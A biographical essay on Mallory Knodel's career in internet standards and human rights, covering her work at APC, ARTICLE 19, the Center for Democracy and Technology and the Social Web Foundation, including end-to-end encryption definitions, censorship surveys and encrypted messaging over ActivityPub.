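# The career of Mallory Knodel: APC, ARTICLE 19, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Social Web Foundation

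## APC, ARTICLE 19 and the entry into internet standards, 2012 to early 2020

Mallory Knodel is an American technologist who works on how the internet's infrastructure affects human rights. She is executive director of the Social Web Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes social media running on open protocols (protocols are shared rules computers use to exchange data). She has spent much of her career in the organisations where engineers write those protocols, and she came to them from activism rather than the technology industry. When she left the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 in early 2020, she was already co-chairing a research group on protocols and human rights.

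### Training and activist work

The Org, a directory of company staff, lists Knodel's degrees as a bachelor's in physics and mathematics from Drake University and a master's in science education from the City University of New York. ITIF's *Mallory Knodel*, a biography from a Washington think tank, lists the same two degrees. According to The Org, she was a self-employed communications and technology consultant from 2007 to 2011. Speakerinnen's *Mallory Knodel*, her profile on a directory of women speakers, also lists work with grassroots organisations in Bolivia, France, Palestine and the UK, but doesn't name the groups or give dates.

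Knodel also worked at May First/People Link, a small website and email host in Brooklyn whose customers, called members, are almost all nonprofits and grassroots groups in Mexico and the United States. She told the interview site CanvasRebel that she was May First's international outreach coordinator during a two-year effort to bring 18,000 activists to Detroit. She remembered her mentor there, Alfredo Lopez, advising her to build relationships because she would be working with the same people for her entire career. She also told the site that communities should own and operate their own technology, which is roughly what May First's members do. She later sat on May First's leadership committee while working for ARTICLE 19.

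### APC and ARTICLE 19

Knodel next worked for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of which May First is a member. APC's *Northern America* page includes a 2021 feature on May First, part of a series about member organisations. APC's *Are you a journalist?* describes the network's community as activists who use the internet to improve people's lives, with a strong focus on the global South. APC's staff run a women's rights programme and a global policy unit, and the network is formally committed to free software and open standards.

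Her title there varies with the source. The Org lists her as "technology specialist" and Speakerinnen as "senior technical coordinator", and by 2018 she was described as technology policy lead, focused on digital media and internet governance. The titles suggest a move from running systems towards policy work, but they are weak evidence of what she did day to day. Outside that job, she gave cybersecurity advice from 2013 onwards to the governments of the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of states that cooperate on human rights online, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Mallory Knodel*.

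ARTICLE 19 takes its name from the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Knodel was its head of digital and lived in Nairobi for at least part of that time. She described her specialism as cybersecurity policy advocacy. According to a later post-holder's biography on the conference site GLOBSEC, the digital programme tries to get human rights considered in the design, standardisation and deployment of internet infrastructure. In practice, this means going to standards meetings.

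Sources disagree slightly about when Knodel moved from APC to ARTICLE 19. The Org lists her at APC from January 2012 to December 2017 and at ARTICLE 19 from January 2018 to February 2020. But World Movement for Democracy's *Mallory Knodel* (2018), a speaker page dated 9 March 2018, describes her as ARTICLE 19's head of digital and "also the technology policy lead" for APC. Her Speakerinnen profile, from her ARTICLE 19 years, refers to APC in the past tense. Either the jobs overlapped for a few months or someone used an old biography. The Org's entry cannot settle the question because it is out of date and still lists her as chief technology officer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Washington group she joined in March 2020. She was certainly at ARTICLE 19 by March 2018, but the end date of her APC job is uncertain by some months.

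### How the standards bodies work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's core technical standards, including HTTP, which carries web pages, and TLS, which encrypts them in transit. People take part as individuals, not as delegates of a company or a state, as the IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, explains in Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025). They do most of the work on public mailing lists and meet three times a year. The IETF counted 1,213 people on site and 864 online at its Prague meeting in March 2019. Working groups seek "rough consensus" instead of voting, and on the website Hackcurio the anthropologist Corinne Cath describes participants humming to show support for a proposal.

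The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) is the IETF's sister body for longer-term questions. Its research groups publish findings, not standards. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which Knodel joined in 2022, gives the IETF long-range technical direction. It also oversees the IRTF and, according to the IAB's *Call for Nominations* (2018), selects the IRTF's chair.

A proposal in any of these places begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post and that expires after six months unless its authors renew it. If the aim is a standard, an IETF working group adopts the draft and revises it until the group's chairs judge that there is rough consensus. The whole IETF can then object during a "last call" before a steering group decides whether to approve it. An approved draft becomes an RFC, a numbered document that nobody can change once it is published. A research document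 needs consensus in its research group and approval from a separate IRTF steering group, and is published as an RFC with a notice that it is not a standard.

Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency gave rights groups a reason to take part in internet standards work. The IETF responded in 2014 with RFC 7258, which classes pervasive monitoring as an attack that protocol designers should work against. Engineers disagreed about whether this made protocols political. In her 2021 study of the IETF, *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath quotes one engineer who thought the document was "probably about right", since some people thought it overreached and others thought it too weak.

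In Hendrix's podcast *The Open Internet is Dead. What Comes Next?* (2025), Knodel said that "people like me" and organisations such as ARTICLE 19 and the American Civil Liberties Union started getting involved in standards bodies in 2014 and 2015 because they were worried about privacy, free expression and a few companies' hold on online services. She argued that dominant companies take part in standards work and propose technologies that push the internet's evolution in directions that suit them. On that view, rights groups would have had reason to attend even without Snowden's disclosures. A few public-interest technologists had already been attending for years, but they had lacked a group of their own.

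### The human rights method

According to Cath, two human rights advocates told the IETF in October 2014 that they wanted to study how protocols affect human rights and to write guidelines for engineers. The core of the group that followed was a lawyer who ran a digital rights organisation in Brazil, a technologist at a free-expression organisation in the UK, and a long-time IETF engineer from the United States. Knodel was not among them. The summary of an episode of Evan Henshaw-Plath's podcast credits her with having "convinced the IETF" to evaluate protocols for their human rights implications, which overstates her role.

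The IRTF chartered the Human Rights Protocol Considerations (HRPC) research group in November 2015. According to the charter, announced in *New Research Group chartered* (Eggert, 2015), the features of the internet that help people exercise their rights may degrade if nobody defines them and considers them when designing protocols. HRPC was to investigate the connection between protocols and human rights, concentrating on freedom of expression and of assembly, and to propose guidelines modeled on an existing RFC about privacy.

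The first result was RFC 8280, by Niels ten Oever, then at ARTICLE 19, and Cath, then at the Oxford Internet Institute. They posted a first version, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, under their own names in March 2016. By February 2017 the research group had adopted the text and reached version 10, and the RFC came out that October. Ten Oever and Cath's 2017 draft describes a three-step method. They first propose a vocabulary for discussing rights and protocols together. They then map technical concepts onto human rights, tying connectivity, for example, to freedom of expression. Last, they turn the map into guidelines that an engineer can apply to a draft.

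Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever reworked that last step. Grover and ten Oever's draft of February 2024 bore the version number 21, and in September it became RFC 9620. Grover and ten Oever (2024), in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, set out questions under twenty topics and a miscellaneous heading, usually with an example and the rights at stake. They also describe five ways to carry out a review, which reviewers often combine:

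- work through the questionnaire;
- read the draft closely and think about what it might do to networks or society;
- interview the authors and other experts;
- interview people whom the protocol affects;
- study the running code, once there is some.

Anyone may do a review, and an early review is more likely to change the design than one at last call. The guidelines give no general advice on how to balance rights against other design goals, because Grover and ten Oever think IETF protocols differ too much.

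TLS makes a good test case. One server may host thousands of websites, so a browser opening an encrypted connection has to say which site it wants, using a TLS field called Server Name Indication. In the original design, the browser sends that name in plaintext, before encryption starts. The question under "content signals" is whether a protocol includes plaintext elements that someone could use for differential treatment. TLS does in this design, because an internet provider that cannot read the page can still read the site's name and block the site or slow it down. The follow-up question is whether the protocol could leak less to the network. It could, because the browser can encrypt the name too, with a key it has fetched beforehand.

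The "intermediaries" question asks whether the protocol allows for special functions at points between the two ends. A readable site name, for example, allows for filtering. Grover and ten Oever point out that once the name is encrypted, network operators need control of an endpoint to monitor what it does. Encryption helps a reader in a censored country but is a nuisance for a school that filters its network by site name, and engineers have to weigh these effects themselves.

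A third question, under "reliability", is whether the protocol can resist malicious degradation. This is a problem for the encrypted version, because a censor can block every connection that hides the name and wait for browsers to retry with the name showing. Grover and ten Oever recall that earlier attackers similarly exploited TLS's ability to fall back to insecure ciphers. A designer must therefore choose between letting the connection fail and exposing the name, and it is useful to have to make that choice in writing. The example somewhat overstates the method's value, though, because TLS engineers were already working on the encrypted field when RFC 9620 came out.

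Knodel wrote neither document, and the two RFCs in the IETF's *Mallory Knodel* profile are on other subjects, but she chaired the group. The earliest firm date for her as chair is 18 September 2019, when the IRTF's chair, Colin Perkins, circulated a list of research group chairs that included Avri Doria and Knodel for HRPC. The list is preserved in Montpetit (2019), *Changes to IRSG membership*. Knodel therefore became a chair while at ARTICLE 19, though the date is unclear, and RFC 9620 dates from her time as chair. In June 2026 the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations* page listed her as the only chair, although Knodel still wrote on her own site that she co-chairs the group.

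### Influence and criticism

About 75 people were active in HRPC between 2014 and 2017, split roughly evenly between industry, advocacy groups and universities, and its sessions drew up to 120 people. But its members had little success in getting engineers to use RFC 8280, according to Cath, who followed the IETF from 2016 to 2020, took part in 14 of its meetings and did 65 interviews.

Cath attributes this to a belief she calls "protocol non-prescriptiveness", which holds that the IETF offers standards anyone may adopt or ignore and should not tell people how to use them. Many engineers used "connectivity" to mean machines reaching machines, while the advocates meant people. One engineer agreed that human rights are important but said controversy begins when they restrict the daily practices of the companies and others involved. Another associated human rights with the International Telecommunication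 Union, a UN agency, and its diplomatic speeches.

Only a few RFCs had a human rights section when she wrote. One was RFC 8492, published in February 2019, which describes a way to secure TLS connections with passwords. Its human rights section presents the right "to keep and bear arms" as an example of the most fundamental right, and the protocol as a weapon for self-defence. Cath reads this as advocacy for guns in the language of human rights. It also shows that a human rights section can contain anything.

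Cath co-wrote RFC 8280, thanks Knodel for comments on the article, and by 2026 was interim director of digital at ARTICLE 19. These ties give some reason for caution when she blames the engineers' culture, but less when she reports that her own document had few users. Her criticism has sharpened over time. In her doctoral thesis, *Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth 2021), she accuses IETF technologists of "engineered innocence", meaning that they reject political questions about human rights but step in when something threatens their own commitment to liberty and autonomy. In *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (Cath 2026), she argues that a confrontational working style puts women and non-commercial participants at a disadvantage in a body that is formally open to all. The same complaint recurred in the 2020 dispute over the terms "master" and "slave".

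In a Northeastern University study, *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force*, Morrell and Riedl (2025) collected the 3,377 emails in the public IETF archive from 1992 to early 2025 that contain the phrase "human rights". They used the language model GPT-4o to score each email 1 if the writer supported integrating human rights into standards, -1 if the writer opposed it, and 0 if the email was neutral or irrelevant. They then split the senders into those who first appeared before 2013 and those who came later.

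The newcomers were more active and, on average, more supportive, and many more of them wrote from ".org" addresses, which fits Knodel's memory of when the rights groups arrived. Their support was mostly limited to one mailing list. The averages below, by list and by group of senders, come from Northeastern University's summary of the study.

| Mailing list | Senders from before 2013 | Senders from 2013 on |
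|---|---|---|
| HRPC list | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| General IETF discussion list | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Morrell and Riedl conclude that the advocates shaped the discussion on their own list and had limited success beyond it. Cath's finding matches theirs but comes from a quite different method, which is the best reason to believe both. The numbers are less precise than they look, though, because the data omit engineers who argue for encrypting site names without writing "human rights", and anyone the advocates persuaded in informal conversation. The two columns also compare different people, so the lower figure on the general list does not mean that anyone changed their mind.

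In *Requiem for a Dream* (2019), Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei object to the idea of securing rights through internet architecture. In their abstract they call human rights "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment", and they think the talk of protocols oversimplifies how technology and society affect each other. If they are right, encrypting a site's name gives limited protection against a government that can pressure the website's owner, and the remedy lies with courts and legislatures.

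Cath replies that Mueller and Badiei attribute the failure to how the advocates framed the problem and barely examine the culture that received them. She thinks the barriers can be overcome. Cath and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had earlier argued that standards work is inherently political and that the IETF has a moral obligation to foster human rights. Their argument, even if correct, does not show that such efforts work. Grover and ten Oever concede more to the critics, stating at the outset that nobody can deduce a protocol's impact from its design alone and that a full assessment has to cover how people implement and use it. The most useful evidence would be a protocol whose design changed because of a human rights review. Cath's article does not name one, and Morrell and Riedl counted emails rather than protocol changes.

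## Chief technology officer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, 2020 to 2024

Knodel became chief technology officer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in March 2020, according to The Org. A standards draft she signed for ARTICLE 19 in March 2019 had CDT's name on it by July 2020, which fits that date. She still had the title in July 2024, when she spoke in *Star Monitor*, a session on internet governance at the HOPE hacker conference. By September she was at the Social Web Foundation.

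CDT is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, with an office in Brussels, that tries to promote democratic values by shaping technology policy and architecture. Knodel mostly published technical documents there, some written with CDT's lawyers, which she then took to standards bodies and policymakers. Her biography on the International Telecommunication Union's website lists encryption and censorship circumvention as her focus.

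Alongside the job, Knodel continued to advise the Freedom Online Coalition and sat on the advisory committee of the Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools against censorship and surveillance. A later biography also lists her on the steering committee of the Global Encryption Coalition, an alliance that campaigns for strong encryption. Her role there is somewhat relevant to her encryption work, because she cited the coalition as a source.

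### Defining end-to-end encryption

Knodel, Baker and colleagues (2021) posted the first version of an Internet-Draft called *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* in February 2021. Knodel, Celi and colleagues (2023) posted the last, version 11, in June 2023. They wanted a shared definition because policy decisions about encryption can affect the security of the internet.

They define an end-to-end encrypted service as one that provides four properties between the "ends" of a conversation:

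- confidentiality, meaning that only the sender and intended recipients can read a message, and that everyone in a group sees the same list of members;
- integrity, meaning that the recipient can detect any change made in transit;
- authentication, meaning that sender and recipient can verify each other's identities;
- forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who breaks into a phone today cannot decrypt messages captured earlier, usually because the app keeps replacing its keys and destroying the old ones.

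An end may be a user, the user's device or a set of devices that the user controls. A server that passes messages along is not an end. A service can encrypt every message and still fail the definition. If a provider secretly adds a police account to a group chat, for example, the members no longer share an accurate list of who is reading.

Knodel and colleagues rule out scanning on the phone too. An app could compare each photo with a database of prohibited images before encrypting it, without affecting the encryption itself. But they require the app to perform functions only for its user, not for any other party, even one that claims to have the user's consent. They also reject key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the keys, and any other deliberate "backdoor".

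Part of this rests on the draft's weakest section, which covers what users expect. Knodel and colleagues quote the Global Encryption Coalition as evidence that users expect nobody to scan their messages, but cite no survey of users. They also concede that spam filters, anti-virus plugins and fraud protection conflict with the privacy of an encrypted app, though many users presumably expect those too.

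Knodel asked for time to present the draft definition of end-to-end encryption to the IETF's security engineers in July 2021. Eliot Lear, another participant, replied in *Requesting agenda time for draft-knodel-e2ee-definition* (2021) that he hoped she did not mean to redefine a term in use since at least 1984. He thought the draft was an aspirational model. The final version partly supports his view, since its conclusion describes end-to-end encryption as a technology that is constantly improving to achieve the ideal the document defines.

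The draft still got quite far. In October 2022, a reviewer from the IETF's security directorate rated it ready, and by April 2023 Paul Wouters, one of the area directors who decide on publication, was evaluating it. Knodel and colleagues posted no revisions after June, and the draft expired in December without becoming an RFC. The IETF's page for it gives no reason. Knodel and colleagues had requested only "informational" status, so publication would not have made it a standard.

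### Moderating messages the service cannot read

Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) also used the definition in *Outside Looking In*, a CDT report on whether a service can detect abusive or illegal content in messages it cannot read. The seven authors, from CDT and Brown University, are listed alphabetically, so Knodel's share of the work is unclear. A version posted for academic readers, *Outside Looking In* (2022), followed in February 2022.

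Kamara and colleagues compared five methods on whether they let anyone except the sender and recipients learn something about a message, and whether they created new security weaknesses. The two that passed were user reporting and the analysis of metadata, such as a message's size, time and sender.

User reporting passes because one of the people in the conversation chooses to disclose the message. The service then needs to confirm that the report is genuine, which it can do with a technique called message franking. The sender's app attaches a commitment, which works like a sealed fingerprint of the text, to each encrypted message. The service tags the message in transit without being able to read it. If the recipient reports the message, the service checks the text against the commitment. This prevents the sender from denying a message they sent and the recipient from inventing one.

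Facebook already used franking in its encrypted Secret Conversations, but its method for attachments had a flaw. Researchers showed in 2018 that a sender could create a harmless file and an abusive one that encrypted to the same data under two different keys. Facebook might then mistake the abusive file for a duplicate and leave it untagged, so the recipient's report would fail.

Users also lose some privacy with franking. Signal and WhatsApp both use a protocol designed so that recipients can be sure who wrote to them but can't prove it to anyone else. Franking removes some of this deniability, because it lets recipients prove to the service who sent a message. Deniability is optional in Knodel's definition, so franking is compatible with that definition, but a dissident whose contact turns informer might need deniability.

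Metadata analysis can, for example, pick out an account that sends far more messages than normal, which suggests spam. WhatsApp said it banned over 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of child sexual abuse material, using signals such as unencrypted profile pictures. Kamara and colleagues consider the method safe as long as the analysis stays on the user's device and does not store, use or send decrypted messages. This view is hard to reconcile with their WhatsApp example, because a company cannot ban an account without learning something about it, and with the definition draft, in which Knodel and her co-authors want services to reduce what anyone can infer from metadata.

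The other three methods did worse. Tracing schemes identify who forwarded a message. If A sends a message to B, who forwards it to C, C's report exposes both A and B, although neither chose to disclose anything. In a chain of a thousand people, one report could expose everyone before the person who made it. India's 2021 rules required services with more than five million registered users to identify a message's originator. Kamara and colleagues rejected this requirement too, because it reveals a sender's identity to a third party.

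Perceptual hashing turns an image into a short fingerprint that stays similar after small edits, so that a service can match it against fingerprints of known abuse images. If the matching happens on a server, the service learns something about the message, even if only whether the image matched. If it happens on the phone, the phone has to store the fingerprints, and an offender can test altered images against them until one gets through. A government could also add political images to the list of images to be matched.

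Kamara and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of reported abuse images had been reported only once, so matching against known images would miss much of the material. But that figure counts distinct images, so the remaining 16%, which matching could catch, could still account for a large share of all reports.

The fifth method uses machine learning on the phone to flag content that nobody has seen before. Kamara and colleagues thought it might preserve encryption if no information left the device, but they did not consider it ready.

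### The case for detection

In 2020 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, India, Japan, Australia and New Zealand called for greater law enforcement access to encrypted communications. *Content Moderation on End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, a legal analysis in a Georgetown journal, describes the complaint that encryption prevents platforms and authorities from responding to child exploitation, malware, scams and disinformation. Some officials have gone further and called encryption inherently incompatible with effective moderation.

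User reporting works well against harassment because the victim receives the message and can report it. When two offenders exchange images of child abuse, though, neither has any reason to tell the service, and the child isn't part of the conversation. That leaves metadata analysis, the other method Kamara and colleagues prefer, but they ask for more research to measure how well both methods work.

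Princeton CITP's *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2019) takes a position between the two sides. It treats moderation and police access to messages as different technical problems with different possible designs. Its author thought some forms of moderation might be compatible with encryption, and included automatic detection of known content among the properties worth studying.

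When a European Commission report on detecting abuse material leaked in 2020, the coalition replied in *What the European Commission's leaked report got wrong about online security* that every method in the report would require some form of backdoor and put all users, including children, at greater risk. Kamara and colleagues add that no technical feature distinguishes an abuse image from any other image, so whoever writes the list for a system that detects one kind of content can make it detect any other kind.

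This is a strong argument against trusting a promise that scanning will stay narrow, but it does not settle how much risk to accept in return for finding abused children. The report shows that scanning is inconsistent with one definition of end-to-end encryption, which Knodel had helped write and the IETF never adopted. Someone who would accept a "match" signal for known abuse images could agree with nearly all of the report's technical analysis and still reject its conclusion.

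### The dispute over "master" and "slave"

Engineers have long called a device that controls others the "master" and the others "slaves", and a list of blocked items a "blacklist". Knodel began to challenge these terms before she joined CDT. She did so with Niels ten Oever, who had co-written the first human rights RFC and was then at the University of Amsterdam. In *Terminology, Power and Offensive Language*, Knodel and ten Oever (2019) argued that both sets of terms were normal in engineering but offensive in society, and proposed alternatives.

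Knodel and ten Oever (2020) still wanted the July 2020 version to become a Best Current Practice, a type of RFC that records the IETF's agreed advice. That version applied to new documents and drafts in progress, but not to existing RFCs. In a later version, Knodel and ten Oever (2022) argued that more inclusive language would help knowledge spread and make participation in the IETF more diverse.

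Some replies were hostile. In autumn 2021 one participant wrote in *Terminology draft revised* that the authors were "humorless scolds", that there was "nothing technical about any of this" and that the IETF should kill the draft. Others accepted the aim but disliked the method. A participant in the thread *draft-knodel-terminology-02* predicted that a list of banned words would not get far in a body that works by rough consensus. He also thought "inclusive" and "oppressive" were value judgments and preferred "unprofessional".

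A participant raised a better objection in *WG Review*, which concerned a proposed working group on the subject. The participant asked for principles instead of a list, because a writer can exclude people without using any of the disputed words. They also warned that outsiders ignore the labels on IETF documents and that at least one agency was already treating the draft as the IETF's position. Gondwana (2020) had offered a rival draft, *Effective Terminology*, which started from the IETF's reputation and its lack of coercive power.

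The warning about labels was partly right. While the IETF was still arguing about the draft, the US standards agency NIST cited it in guidance to its own staff on inclusive language. A participant complained about the citation in *Guidance for NIST Staff on Using Inclusive Language in Documentary Standards* (2021), but NIST had correctly stated that the draft did not reflect IETF consensus.

Knodel and ten Oever lowered their aim in stages. By October 2021 they were seeking publication as an independent submission, a route for RFCs that don't need the IETF's agreement. In 2022 they still had to respond to a review, and by July 2023 they had let the draft expire and it was no longer on any route to publication. That August they posted a fourteenth version, which presents the text as an "artefact" of the discussion (Knodel and ten Oever, 2023), but the draft never became an RFC.

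### The Internet Architecture Board and online meetings

Despite these disputes, the IETF's nominating committee chose Knodel for a leadership role on the IAB, as announced in *NomCom 2021-2022*. She took her seat at the Vienna meeting in March 2022 and served one two-year term. In January 2024 the IAB (2024) thanked her as an outgoing member, and her successors started that March.

She also co-chaired a working group on the IETF's own meetings. The IETF set it up during the COVID-19 pandemic as *Stay Home Meet Only Online*, with Amelia Andersdotter and Suresh Krishnan as chairs. Knodel had replaced Andersdotter by the time the IETF rechartered the group, which later changed "Only" in its name to "Occasionally". It produced four RFCs between October 2021 and December 2023, on cancelling meetings, running hackathons, organising fully online meetings and charging remote participants.

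The document on fees, RFC 9501, matters most in practice. Mirja Kühlewind, Jonathan Reed and Rich Salz wrote it, and unlike the terminology draft, it became a Best Current Practice. According to the group's list of drafts, its principle is that people must have a free option for taking part in IETF meetings online. Travel costs and fees keep small nonprofits, the sort of organisation Knodel came from, away from standards meetings, so a free option helps them. Knodel's task as a chair was to judge whether the group agreed on the text.

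### Three RFCs that are not standards

Knodel's IETF profile lists three RFCs under her name. All three are informational and contain no technical specifications. One is a survey of censorship, agreed on by a research group, and the other two are reports of IAB workshops.

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) appeared as RFC 9505, with Knodel as the last of six authors. It describes how each technique works, its drawbacks for the censor and where researchers have observed it. The project was already well under way at CDT when Knodel joined it, having reached version 07 (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2019) a year before she arrived.

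Interference with the domain name system (DNS) is a good example. When someone types in a site's name, the browser requests the site's numerical address from a DNS server. On some Chinese networks, equipment along the route inspects these requests. If the name is on a blocklist, the equipment sends back a false address and the browser goes to the wrong place. Anyone can observe this by sending DNS requests to an unused address in China. Because no machine there can answer, a request for an uncensored site gets no reply, but a request for a censored site gets a forged one.

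Users can easily get around the technique by switching to a DNS server abroad or using a virtual private network. Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube this way for almost a week in March 2014, and Twitter became more popular until internet providers also blocked IP addresses. The providers eventually hijacked requests to foreign DNS servers, including Google's.

In January 2014 a faulty configuration in China sent all requests passing through its national firewall to a single domain, causing what may have been the largest internet outage in history. Even when the equipment works as intended, it can send false DNS answers to people in other countries whose requests cross the censor's network. Hall and colleagues call DNS interference a "partial, difficult, and less-than-ideal censorship mechanism". Many European countries nevertheless use DNS blocking against child abuse material, illegal gambling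 and copyright infringement.

In 2020, China began blocking every TLS connection that hides the site name. A censor can do this with little disruption while few people use the feature, but the disruption grows as more sites and browsers adopt it.

Encryption also hides traffic from school networks and companies, which was the subject of an online IAB workshop in October 2022. Knodel sat on its programme committee and wrote the workshop report, RFC 9490, with two colleagues. *Report from the IAB Workshop on Management Techniques in Encrypted Networks (M-TEN)* (Knodel, Hardaker and Pauly, 2024) describes machine learning models that recognise applications from patterns in encrypted traffic, but can become less accurate within a week as those patterns change.

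They also describe an experiment in which a user's device used a zero-knowledge proof to show the network that the site it was looking up was not on a blocklist, without revealing which site it was. The method worked but was too slow for practical use. The participants doubted that any single approach would suit every network, and did not know whether operators would accept more encryption in exchange for such proofs.

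Knodel and her co-authors took this material from presentations and notes "without interpretation or validation" and did not try to record a consensus. The IAB approved the report as worth keeping, but this approval did not endorse the views in it or make any of the proposals a standard.

RFC 9707, *Report from the IAB Workshop on Barriers to Internet Access of Services* (Kühlewind, Dhody and Knodel, 2025), has the same status. It covers a January 2024 workshop, held near the end of Knodel's IAB term, on what stops people from using internet services even when they have a connection. Sessions dealt with community-owned networks, the digital divide and censorship. One speaker presented tests of 4,379 blocked websites on India's six major internet providers. Each provider blocked between 1,892 and 3,721 of them, but only 1,115 were blocked by all six, so the sites an Indian user could reach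 depended partly on their provider.

The speakers on censorship all wanted governments and providers to publish their blocklists and tell users when they block a page. Kühlewind and colleagues' list of takeaways from the workshop includes protocols that make filtering more transparent. They also suggest that the community might consider a new group on censorship. Knodel had left the IAB and CDT by the time the report came out in February 2025, and the report gave her address as New York University.

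## The Social Web Foundation and the Internet Exchange newsletter, 2024 to 2026

Knodel left CDT to start the Social Web Foundation, a nonprofit, with Evan Prodromou and Tom Coates. It launched in September 2024 to promote the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers whose users can follow and message one another. Knodel became executive director. Prodromou, a co-author of ActivityPub, the protocol most of the fediverse runs on, became research director. Coates, a product designer who had worked for the BBC and Yahoo, became product director, though by May 2026 the foundation listed him as a founder and advisor.

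In its launch announcement, the Social Web Foundation promised to teach people about the social web, inform policymakers, extend ActivityPub and build tools that make it easier to use. Eleven companies and projects backed the foundation, including Mastodon, which makes the best-known fediverse software; Automattic, which runs WordPress.com; and Meta, whose Threads app connects to the fediverse. Knodel called the foundation the best chance to create conditions in which new social media "operates with zero harm". No one can guarantee that on a network open to strangers, and the foundation's projects are more modest.

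### How ActivityPub carries a post

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, made the ActivityPub protocol a standard in 2018. According to ActivityPub Rocks!, a website for developers, one half of the protocol connects a user's app to a server, and the other connects servers to each other.

Suppose Ana has an account on one server and Ben, who follows her, has an account on another. When Ana writes a post, her app wraps it in a "Create" activity and sends it to her outbox, an address on her server. Her server gives the post a permanent ID, stores it, looks up her followers and sends a copy to Ben's inbox on his server. Ben's app reads it from the inbox. If he replies, his reply travels the same way in reverse. The two servers can run different software, and they exchange posts directly rather than through a central company.

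Ben's server also needs to know that the post came from Ana's, so her server signs each request with a cryptographic key and his checks the signature. Prodromou (2026), in *Upgrading Fediverse Cryptography*, calls this the main method of authentication on the fediverse. The signature proves who sent a post but does not hide the text from either server.

### Money and critics

The Social Web Foundation secured $416,316 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, gave $286,316 for two ActivityPub projects, encrypted messaging and tags.pub. Meta gave $100,000, and the Project Liberty Institute gave $30,000 for work on AI and the social web, which included a workshop and report in New Delhi.

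Meta provided less than a quarter of the total, but its grant was the only core support, which pays for an organisation's general running. Meta also has a stake in the foundation's work, because Threads uses ActivityPub and the foundation advises the European Commission on the Digital Markets Act, which can require large platforms to work with competitors' services. A fediverse user who distrusts Meta could reasonably ask whether the foundation would press for rules that hurt its donor.

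The foundation says it is an independent, public-interest institution. Any grantee would say this, so Knodel's public statements are better evidence. In October 2025, the year of Meta's grant, she told Hendrix that "we have to start dismantling" the big technology companies, and in 2026 she argued for requiring dominant platforms to adopt open protocols. The money has evidently not stopped her from criticising companies like Meta. It is harder to tell whether the money affects which projects the foundation chooses. Meta might also find an ActivityPub requirement easier to meet than its rivals would, because Threads already uses the protocol.

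Readers who replied to the launch announcement on the forum of NodeBB, a maker of discussion software, had other complaints. One disliked that the founders called themselves "leaders" of the movement and wanted representatives instead. Another thought adding encrypted messages to the fediverse was a bad idea.

The announcement also equated the "social web" with the fediverse, and the fediverse with ActivityPub. That definition leaves out Bluesky, a social network that runs on a different open protocol. It is convenient for a foundation whose research director helped write ActivityPub, but misleading for a policymaker who wants to know what alternatives to the big platforms exist.

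The foundation has since widened its work to other protocols. It took part in discussions of Bluesky's protocol at the IETF and invited people working on a third protocol, DSNP, to a session at RightsCon, a human rights conference. But it still prefers ActivityPub, the only protocol it has a stated aim of extending.

The Social Web Foundation's plans for 2026 included research with the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan on the harms women report to feminist helplines. APC, Knodel's former employer, is paying for that project. The Social Web Foundation also expected a gift from the Interledger Foundation that would let it make its own grants to fediverse developers.

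### Encrypted direct messages

A direct message on the fediverse is normally a post with a short list of recipients. ActivityPub's privacy controls do not hide the text from server operators, as Prodromou explained in the Social Web Foundation's *Implementing Encrypted Messaging over ActivityPub*. If Ana writes privately to Ben, the operators of both their servers can read the message, and a court or a hacker could get it from either server.

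Knodel, Prodromou and Coates adapted Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard for encrypting group conversations end to end. The W3C's Social Web Incubator Community Group, or SWICG, now develops the resulting specification. A message would travel as follows:

1. Ben's app creates a set of keys, keeps the private ones on his device and publishes the public ones in a "key package" linked to his profile.
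2. Ana's app fetches the key package, checks that it belongs to Ben's profile and uses it to add him to an encrypted group, which may have only two members.
3. Her app encrypts the message and puts the result inside an ordinary Create activity.
4. The servers deliver that activity from her outbox to his inbox like any other post.
5. Ben's app checks the inbox from time to time, finds the message and decrypts it.

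Likes, edits and deletions are sent the same way, encrypted inside a new Create activity. For an ordinary post, each would be a separate type of activity that a server could recognise.

The servers can still see who is writing to whom, when, and how large the message is. The specification forbids sending encrypted messages to a collection such as "all my followers", so Ana's app has to list every recipient by name, and both servers learn who is in the conversation. A message's size can also reveal what kind of content it holds, since an encrypted like is shorter than an encrypted photo. Apps can disguise this by padding messages to similar lengths or sending empty ones that the recipient's app discards.

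A dishonest server operator is a more serious problem. Ben's server manages the list of his key packages, so its operator could add a key of their own, and Ana's app might then encrypt messages to the operator as well. The operator could also show Ana one list and Ben another. SWICG suggests that Ana and Ben compare fingerprints of their keys, but this works only if they actually do it. The design therefore protects people well against a curious operator but less well against one who is prepared to cheat. Knodel's definition of end-to-end encryption requires that people can verify whom they are talking to, so it matters a good deal how easy the apps make this check.

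Many servers remove dangerous code from incoming posts, but each user's app would have to do this for encrypted posts. Moderators could no longer read a private message unless somebody in the conversation reported it.

The NodeBB reader who opposed the idea wanted private messages kept off ActivityPub servers and thought developers should improve encrypted email instead. Another reader answered that they wouldn't give their email address to the people they would message on Mastodon, and that many people also use that address to log in to other services. This is a good reason to keep messages within the fediverse. Prodromou argues that the lack of encryption has held back adoption and public trust, but he gives no figures for either.

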